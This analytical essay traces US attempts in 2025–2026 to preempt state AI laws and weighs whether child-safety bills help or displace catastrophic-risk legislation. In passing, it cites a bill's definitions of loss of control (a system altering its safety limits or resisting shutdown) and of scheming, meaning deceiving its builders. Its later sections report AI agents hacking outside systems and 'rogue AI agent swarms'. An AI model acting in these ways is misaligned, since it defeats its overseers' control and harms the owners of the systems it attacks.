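The House passed the first version of the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of President Trump's budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, except laws that made AI easier to deploy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House offered no federal rules for chatbots or frontier developers in return.

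A budget bill is attractive because the Senate can pass it with a simple majority, but its provisions have to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of broadband grants. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The draft left unclear whether they would also risk their share of the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, says this ambiguity caused a backlash that forced further revisions.

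Marsha Blackburn was the Republican whose support Cruz most needed. She was trying to pass KOSA, and her state, Tennessee, had recently outlawed unauthorised AI copies of people's voices. On June 29 the two senators agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child online safety. The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

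That condition could have made the exemption largely useless. A general law against child abuse material burdens AI companies no more than anyone else, but a chatbot law puts all its duties on AI companies. A company could therefore call any of those duties disproportionate, even an easy one such as referring a suicidal user to a hotline. States would have had to win that argument in court for each law, with broadband funding at stake.

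Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. She would accept preemption once those laws had passed, and she did not list a law on catastrophic risk among them.

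Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz knew by then that he had lost and voted to remove his own provision, and other Republicans who voted with him still wanted a single national standard.

The fight did little to help KOSA. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that House Republican leaders already disliked how the bill treated content, and that the moratorium might make it harder to resume talks on it.

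### The defence bill and the December order

Preemption came back in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the House was "looking at" adding it to the annual defence bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Republican leaders had evidently learned from preemption's failure in July, because they considered merging it with federal rules on children's online safety, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025).

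Negotiators also discussed leaving states some authority over children's safety and transparency, a source told TechCrunch, whose story BusinessGhana reprinted as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. The transparency exemption could have mattered a great deal for catastrophic risk because it might have saved California's SB 53. That law, which Governor Newsom had signed that September, mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

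Opponents objected before seeing the text. Adams (2025), writing in the conservative Daily Signal, warned that the provision might nullify many state laws protecting children. A letter from members of Congress, published by Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, listed risks to children's online safety among the harms that states were best placed to address. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also speaks for Public First, whose network is mainly concerned about advanced AI, but he began his statement with children. S&P Global (2025) reported that he called preemption "a massive blow to state laws safeguarding kids online" before mentioning workers and privacy.

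On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. ARI credited the outcome to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

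The White House had a fallback, an executive order that Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had described in draft as having far less force than legislation. Trump signed it on December 11. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies four main jobs:

- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.
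- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws and makes the states that have them ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

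White House advisers also had to draft a preemption bill for Congress, and the order's exemption for child safety applies only to that draft. The advisers could not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and grants have no such exemption, so the task force could sue California over SB 243, its chatbot law, without breaching the order. This reading makes it easier to understand why the White House wrote a memo against Utah's HB 286, a child-safety bill, two months after the order.

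Frontier laws got no exemption. They work largely by making companies publish and report information, so the proposed disclosure standard would compete directly with them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

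### The March 2026 framework

The White House published the advisers' recommendations on March 20 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page document that begins with protections for children. Its exemption for state child safety laws is narrower than the one promised in the December order. The order's exemption was for state laws relating to "child safety protections", whereas the framework exempts "generally applicable laws protecting children" and gives a ban on child sexual abuse material as its example.

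A second passage makes this less clear by preserving state laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children". California could argue that SB 243 is such a law. A company would answer, as NetChoice did in Tennessee, that a law about chatbots isn't generally applicable. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) concluded that the framework did not resolve the old disputes about protecting children and overriding states.

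In place of state rules, the White House asked Congress for parental controls, age checks that might require only a parent's confirmation, and features to reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability". A duty of care like KOSA's leaves a company's liability fairly open, so the framework fit poorly with the bill the White House offered to support three months later.

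The framework would restrict state laws on frontier AI more tightly. It would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects national security. It would also bar them from penalising a developer when a third party uses its model to commit a crime. Most of the AI-assisted weapons attacks that people worry about would be crimes of this kind.

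The federal replacement for those state laws was limited. National-security agencies would make sure they understood frontier models and would plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. The companies would have no new duties, and Congress would create no new body to write rules for them.

### The bipartisan House draft

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for three years of preemption.

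Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. Licensed outside auditors would check them every six months. Companies would report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger was imminent, and could be fined up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license the auditors.

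In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), who researches serious risks from AI, argues that these rules could work better than the state laws they replace because a federal agency could write detailed regulations. California can make a company publish a safety plan but can't make the plan informative, and Bullock cites xAI's as a bare one. Illinois requires audits but lets the company choose and pay its auditor, which rewards auditors for being easy to work with. A federal agency could set minimum standards for both the plans and the audits.

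The draft is also unclear about what would happen to a company whose auditor found its precautions inadequate. The federal centre's authority would expire after three years, at the same time as the preemption ends and states regain their powers.

The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and safety evaluation. It would not preempt laws about the use of AI products after release. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

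The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act was supposed to leave child safety unaffected. Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican behind the SAFE BOTs Act, joined in releasing it and said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Bullock doubts this. Texas prohibits people from developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. This child-safety law regulates AI development, and he thinks the draft would almost certainly override it. Idaho's chatbot law is a less clear case. It regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

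Courts have disregarded this kind of labelling before. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the sales ban effectively did so. A chatbot rule that effectively requires a developer to retrain a model could be struck down for the same reason.

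AI safety groups opposed the preemption even though the draft contained federal versions of the rules they wanted. Carson called it a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. NetChoice broadly supported the draft but disliked what it called the "aggressive auditing regime".

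Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thinks passing it as written would do more harm than good. His main worry is losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a three-year freeze could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. This seems right if Congress does not update the rules during the freeze, and its record on children's privacy since 1998 suggests that it might not.

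### The White House's offer

Four days after the House draft appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a different deal with Blackburn. The White House would support the Senate's KOSA, the NO FAKES Act on copied voices and likenesses, and age verification. In return, Congress would preempt some state AI laws. Blackburn's office said the deal would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

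The length of the preemption is uncertain. Stan says it is three years, but cites Axios, which reported that term only for the House draft. The list of bills also varied. The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* included the App Store Accountability Act and said pro-family groups were pressing for the GUARD Act's protections from chatbots.

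The offer came close to what Blackburn had asked for when she withdrew from the compromise a year earlier. She was also running for governor, and Zweifel-Keegan observed in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that a legislative victory would help her in Tennessee, where Trump had not yet endorsed anyone.

White House staff met several child-safety groups that week, most of them conservative, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Jon Schweppe, who attended, said that advocates expected the proposal to override most state child-safety rules for technology. They would support it only if strong federal rules on the same topics replaced the state ones, according to *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026).

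Richard Blumenthal, who leads KOSA with Blackburn, was much less willing. In late June he said senators had to keep the White House from "forming an alliance with Big Tech", Roll Call reported. His position was awkward because the White House was offering to support his own bill. When Blackburn put KOSA in her AI draft in March, IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* predicted that including it would test Senate Democrats.

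Free-speech groups objected to the child safety bills that the White House would accept in exchange for preempting state AI laws. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warned that together the bills "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it", by letting the FTC punish companies over lawful speech and by ending anonymous use. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, sympathised with the administration's wish for relief from state AI rules but urged it to reject the deal, saying preemption on these terms would be "a Pyrrhic victory".

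The White House also met with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI to find out whether they would accept the exchange. Industry has wanted preemption for years, but this deal would affect companies differently. Meta and Google run services that KOSA would regulate, so they would take on substantial obligations in return for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic would get the same relief with few obligations, because KOSA probably doesn't cover general assistants. A trade group that represents social media companies would therefore find the offer much harder to accept than a company that only sells AI.

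By June 24 the talks were in trouble, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), because the House and Senate disagreed about KOSA, child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and White House factions disagreed about how much to preempt. Blackburn said the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care", but House leaders had just left that provision out of the KIDS Act. Chuck Grassley and Richard Durbin, who lead the Senate Judiciary Committee, were trying to get their own child-safety measures into the defence bill without preemption.

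Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on July 20 but did not endorse the package, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Two weeks later, the Commerce Committee approved KOSA as a standalone bill. In late September, as senators began their last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election concerned electricity costs.

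### Which state laws would have survived

Four laws show how differently the proposals would work. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, while SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act cover frontier developers. The fourth is Utah's HB 286, treated here as if it had been enacted, which combines both subjects by requiring separate plans for children and catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | SB 243 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Combined law (HB 286) |
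|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Doubtful, because its duties all fall on AI | Blocked for five years | Child plan doubtful, the rest blocked |
| Bill promised in the December 2025 order | Survives, at least for children | No protection | Child plan survives, the rest has no protection |
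| White House framework, March 2026 | Doubtful, because it is specific to AI | Blocked | Child plan doubtful, the rest blocked |
| House draft, June 2026 | Probably survives | Replaced by federal rules for three years | Child plan doubtful, most of the rest replaced |
| Blackburn's package, June 2026 | Unclear without a text | Unclear, but an obvious target | Unclear without a text |

None of these laws existed when Congress considered the moratorium and the Cruz–Blackburn compromise. California enacted both of its laws in the autumn of 2025, after the moratorium had failed, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Legislators might not have written them if states could not have enforced them.

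SB 243 is the most likely to survive the House draft because most of its duties apply to chatbots already in public use. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that requires changes to training. Companies can usually add a hotline referral without changing the model. They may find it harder to meet SB 1119's rules against flattery and simulated romance that way, so this newer and stronger California law is probably more likely to be preempted than SB 243.

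Every proposal that had a text would end the state frontier laws, although the House draft would at least replace them with federal rules. New York would lose more than California under that draft. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while the federal deadline would normally be 15 days, the same as California's. New York would also lose its requirement that large developers keep information about their ownership on file with the state. California could try to argue that its reporting rule still applies to models already on sale, because those reports concern what happens after deployment, but Trahan's office clearly meant the federal rules to take over.

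A court might block the child protection plan in Utah's HB 286 while leaving SB 243 in force, which is the least expected result. Utah's plan applies only to large frontier developers and requires them to assess risks before releasing a model, and the House draft counts evaluating a model before release as development. Putting child safety and catastrophic risk in one law may win some support for the catastrophic-risk provisions, but it can also expose the child-safety provisions to a preemption clause aimed at frontier developers. Tennessee's version, which put its child-safety duties on chatbot providers, would have had a better chance of surviving preemption.

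### Does an exemption for children expose frontier laws?

Concessions on child safety ought to give the most popular opponents of preemption less reason to fight it. None of the White House's exemptions has covered frontier laws. Blackburn's conditions in 2025 did not cover them either, and the advocates who met White House staff a year later did not mention them. If Congress had passed strong federal rules for chatbots and social media, those advocates could have been satisfied and stopped fighting, even as preemption eliminated SB 53, California's frontier law.

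The conservative lawyer Mike Davis is an example of how child protections might win support for overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 he and Steve Bannon were among the populists who called the moratorium a "clear giveaway to tech giants". In 2026 he endorsed Blackburn's draft, which would also have overridden state AI laws but included protections for children and creators.

Bullock expects organised groups to respond similarly. If the House draft clearly preempted only the state frontier laws, he thinks child-safety advocates would probably support it or stay neutral. He adds that most AI safety groups would change their minds, because federal audits and reporting would replace the state ones. The danger for catastrophic-risk regulation is therefore a bill that exempts child-safety laws but offers nothing in exchange for the frontier laws. The White House framework comes closest to that.

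Supporters of preemption have already tried exempting child safety, and it failed. Cruz offered an exemption in June 2025, but within two days the Senate had voted to remove the whole moratorium on state AI laws. Negotiators considered an exemption again that autumn, but preemption still didn't get into the defence bill. People who cared mainly about children helped defeat both attempts, and so protected state laws on frontier AI that many of them had probably never heard of.

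It is hard to say how much they helped. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium, and the governors were mainly concerned about the power of the states. In June 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was still warning that many senators worried about "trampling" on states' rights. ARI's account of the December victory credits parents along with many others, and ARI has an interest in crediting its allies. Blackburn's withdrawal was probably decisive in July, but she spoke for musicians and conservatives as well as children.

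Exemptions have also failed because they are hard to write. Every attempt so far has left some doubt about which child-safety laws would survive, because of the "undue burden" condition, the phrase "generally applicable" or the line between development and deployment. This doubt arises because a company can make a chatbot safer for children by adding a filter or by retraining the model, and a law that bars states from regulating training may stop them from requiring retraining. As long as that is true, child-safety groups have their own reason to defend states' power to regulate AI development.

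Congress could probably remove most of the doubt by exempting any state law that protects minors from an AI product, including one that requires retraining, and preempting only laws on catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups would then have no stake in the frontier laws beyond general sympathy. Nobody has offered them such a bill yet, so the coalition's success in 2025 is weak evidence that it would oppose one.

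### After the November election

The Democrats' victory ended Republicans' best chance of passing preemption on their own terms. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks they will be unable to do so for at least two years and expects more state laws to fill the gap. Some of the proposals still have a better chance of passing than others, however.

The 2025 moratorium and the Cruz–Blackburn compromise are finished. The December order is still in force because it never depended on Congress, so the Justice Department can keep challenging state laws, including those on child safety. The March framework remains the administration's position but will soon lack a majority in either chamber. Trump never endorsed Blackburn's package, and a Democratic Senate has little reason to revive it in the same form.

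The House draft has better prospects. It had no formal status, so it does not lapse when a Congress ends, and Trahan will be in the majority in January. Democrats could rewrite it with narrower preemption, stronger audits and a clear exemption for children. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doubts that the midterms will end the patchwork of state laws but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

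Any such bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and he may ask for preemption in return for signing. He would have less leverage over KOSA, which had 76 Senate co-sponsors in June 2026, nine more than an override requires if all 100 senators vote. An override would be less certain in the House, which dislikes the bill's duty of care. No bill on frontier developers has nearly as much support. Democrats might therefore get a child-safety law without giving up state AI laws, and then face the demand for preemption when they try to regulate catastrophic risk.

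## Whether child-safety bills help or displace catastrophic-risk bills

A child-safety bill can help or hurt the chances of passing catastrophic-risk rules, even if it contains none itself. Senators who have spent years on KOSA know whom they can work with in the other party, which may make a bill on frontier models easier to write. But a committee can take up only so many bills in a year, and a senator who has voted to restrict chatbots can tell constituents that Congress is dealing with AI.

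### Two bills from the same senators

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lead the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. They also wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which concerns the most capable models and does not mention children. It would make the Energy Department test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Utah's HB 286. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), tells the department to collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which includes:

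- loss of control, for example when a system changes its own safety limits or resists shutdown
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will use the system as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "scheming behavior", meaning that the system deceives the people who built or run it
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets

Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day in violation. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. It would also have to draw up options, including nationalisation, for managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless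 Congress renewed it.

The bill penalizes companies only for refusing the tests, and it gives the department no power to block a release. A company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The main benefit would be evidence, which Congress now gets mostly from the companies. The department could probably ask for an unreleased model, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run.

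By June 2026 the bill had two cosponsors, a Democrat from Connecticut (Blumenthal) and a Republican from Tennessee (Marsha Blackburn), according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Blackburn joined in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). She and Blumenthal lead KOSA, so all three senators behind the evaluation bill also lead a major child-safety bill.

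However, few sponsors of the child-safety bills had also sponsored the evaluation bill. KOSA had 77 sponsors that month, counting Blackburn and her 76 cosponsors, and at most three of them had sponsored the evaluation bill. At most three of the GUARD Act's 20 sponsors had done so. Hawley and Blumenthal are among those 20, and Blackburn was not among the 16 GUARD Act sponsors that BillTrack50 listed in March.

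| | Risk Evaluation Act | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 29, 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
| Senate committee | Commerce | Judiciary |
| Sponsors, including Hawley | 3 by June 2026 | 12 by December 2025, 20 at the latest count |
| Progress by mid-September 2026 | No committee vote | Unanimous committee approval in April |

*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, is the source of the December figure. Seven more Democrats and Republicans cosponsored the bill about children and chatbots within six weeks, but by June only Blackburn had joined Hawley and Blumenthal on the one about loss of control. The two bills had the same lead sponsors and were introduced a month apart, so the sponsors' reputations can't explain the difference. The committees explain part of it, because Hawley sits on Judiciary but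 not on Commerce, and the bills' subjects probably explain the rest.

The dates also count against the idea that child safety brought Hawley and Blumenthal to catastrophic risk. They introduced the evaluation bill before the GUARD Act, and they had published a joint framework for regulating AI in September 2023, two years before the hearing on chatbots. Blackburn fits the idea better. She had worked with Blumenthal on KOSA since 2022, and she signed on to the evaluation bill the same week she released her own AI draft, which contained a programme of the same name. Her work with Blumenthal may well have helped persuade her to sign on, although she could have had other reasons.

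Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was an original cosponsor of the GUARD Act and wrote a separate bill on AI risk. But he is also vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and that role alone would give him reason to worry about AI and national security. These four senators may simply share a willingness to regulate technology companies, which would lead them to support both kinds of bill.

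### Child-safety groups and a letter about catastrophe

Organisations provide stronger evidence that the two causes help each other. On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) published a letter in which 20 organisations argued to Senate leaders that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Several signers, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, have worried about these risks for years. But the signers also included Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, a youth-led group that campaigns for safer social media, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, whose survey Hawley had used at the chatbot hearing.

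The letter calls for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits. It also calls for any federal law to let states set stricter rules. "Additional child chatbot safety requirements" appear near the end, among measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but are not part of the minimum. Child-protection groups therefore endorsed minimum demands that include nothing specific to children.

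Signing a letter takes little commitment. Common Sense Media would show much more by opposing a bill that gave it everything it wanted on chatbots but left out the audits. The demand about state laws also serves child-safety groups directly, since they need states to keep their powers. Still, a senator who received the letter would have found it harder to dismiss catastrophic risk as the preoccupation of a few AI researchers.

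### Cruz's cancelled markup

The best evidence of displacement comes from the Senate Commerce Committee, which has held the evaluation bill since September 2025. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, cancelled a markup scheduled before the August 2026 recess and said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation, according to Stan. On August 5 the committee approved KOSA and two chatbot bills.

There are reasons to doubt that child safety delayed an AI bill much, although Cruz said it took the time that such a bill would have used. Child safety is a convenient reason to give for a delay because few people want to argue with it. Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They still had no agreed text at the end of September, when they were under far more pressure than in July, so they were unlikely to have had one in July.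 Cruz had also led the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws the year before, so a crowded calendar was not the only thing keeping him from regulating AI.

Committee time is not that scarce either, since the committee dealt with several bills in one session in August. Floor time was scarcer, because after the recess the Senate expected to be in Washington for only three weeks before the election, and the House for one. If the negotiators were close to agreement in July, the delay did harm, because a markup then could have left them with a finished bill in September, when senators suddenly wanted one. But nothing public suggests that they were close.

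Passing one AI law can also displace others if legislators then feel they have done enough. This could not have happened in Congress by the start of December, because neither KOSA nor any federal bill on companion chatbots had become law.

### The September talks

As of September 10, senators from both parties were expected to introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). No text ever appeared, but aides and lobbyists described the bill's contents to Reuters.

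The Senate draft would give AI developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A few days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what steps would count as reasonable.

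This was much stronger than the Risk Evaluation Act, which lets a company release a model after a bad test. Unlike the earlier preemption proposals, it would have overridden only state laws on catastrophic risk, so California's chatbot laws would presumably have survived. Charlie Bullock had predicted that child-safety groups would support or ignore a bill that clearly preempted only frontier laws. In the ARI letter, which came five days after Reuters described the draft, signatories including Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies demanded that Congress preserve states' rights to regulate. That is some evidence against Bullock's prediction, though the letter does not mention the draft and nobody had seen a text.

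The talks ran into trouble over how far the bill should go. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, posted her objections on X on September 9. Cantwell wanted experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear or biological weapons. She also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She was not a negotiator, but a bill that needs 60 votes can't easily pass if the committee's senior Democrat objects.

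Republicans were divided as well. Thune thought Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without falling behind in the AI race. John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, wanted industry to work out its own rules before Congress turned some of them into law. According to several senators, Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, the week after the warnings that alarmed investors (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

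Even if senators had agreed, a bill would have faced two more obstacles. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police" and signalled that the House would do nothing before the election. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over these companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill.

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee action before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators disagreed about the bill itself, and the president opposed it. In September, neither Cruz nor anyone else cited child safety as a reason for the failure.

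### Two attempts at a quick vote

Two senators tried to get around the negotiations by asking for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the companies, not the government, would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Republicans blocked both bills.

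A single objection was enough to stop either bill, so the outcome does not show how many senators would have voted for them. Kennedy's bill was blocked even though he is a Republican and it gave the government no switch of its own. Scheduling alone does not explain the failures, because the Senate had passed two of Warner's other bills that week, on health care cybersecurity and IRS customer service.

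### Whether the summer's incidents did more than child safety

Nearly everyone who explained the sudden interest in September attributed it to AI itself. Rozen said the pressure on Congress came from AI agents that had hacked outside systems and from warnings by researchers who had left leading companies. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, resigned partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such agents could do to computer infrastructure.

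Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported several new bipartisan efforts in the week after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. He compared the mood to past crises that led Congress to cooperate. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a kill-switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Unlike Kennedy's bill, theirs would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

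Thune and Klobuchar were building on an AI accountability bill that they had moved through committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call, so the incidents did not start the talks. But the incidents and resignations probably explain why senators were discussing a power to block models within days, after the evaluation bill had made no progress for a year. Child safety had been popular throughout that year without having any such effect.

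Child-safety bills may also have contributed a legal tool, the duty of care. Five weeks after the Commerce Committee approved KOSA's duty of care, the committee's chairman was discussing one for frontier developers with Thune, who had cosponsored KOSA. Years of argument over KOSA had made the phrase familiar to senators and their staff, and had shown that Republicans could vote for it. The drafters could instead have taken the idea from negligence law, which is much older than KOSA. But Republicans who had just approved a duty to protect teenagers from eating disorders would have had trouble objecting in principle to a duty to prevent a biological attack.

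This suggests that the negotiators could borrow a rule from child safety and that the incidents gave them a reason to use it, though neither the rule nor the incidents led to an agreement.

### Since the election

Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January because of the Democrats' victory, so someone else will run any further talks. Cantwell, who would be next in line, has her own framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She also managed KOSA's passage through the committee for the Democrats, so she may be the first chair with a record of trying to advance both child safety and protections against catastrophic AI risks.

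It is unclear what the new majority will do. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming House chairs have lobbied against one because it would take subjects away from their committees, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. A separate AI committee would reduce the competition for time that Cruz's cancelled markup illustrates, since child-safety bills would stay in their current committees. But it would also move catastrophic risk away from the senators with the most experience writing bipartisan technology bills.

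### Three states that passed separate laws

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws regulating frontier developers, and none did so through a child-safety bill.

| Law | Main duties | Final votes | Related laws from the same legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Senate 29–8, after Assembly approval | SB 243 on companion chatbots; age signals from devices and app stores |
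| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Safeguards for AI companions; warning labels on social media |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Publish a safety framework; annual independent audits from 2028 | Democratic majorities in both chambers | Ban on AI therapy, for all ages |

In California, SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, and SB 243, a bill on chatbots, passed within days of each other in September 2025. SB 243 lost three votes in the Senate, while SB 53 lost eight in a chamber with ten Republicans. Child safety was more popular, but SB 53 did not depend on that popularity to pass. It grew out of an earlier fight over catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor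 Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote SB 53 with their report in mind.

New York's vote was more bipartisan. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for the RAISE Act. The version they approved in June 2025 was stricter than the current law and would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with provisions close to California's, which removed the ban.

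New York also has the clearest case of a legislator moving from child safety to catastrophic risk. Andrew Gounardes, the Brooklyn Democrat who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, had sponsored the state's 2024 law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors. Opposing the same companies on that law presumably helped prepare him for the RAISE Act. But the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was a former software engineer whose interest was in AI from the start.

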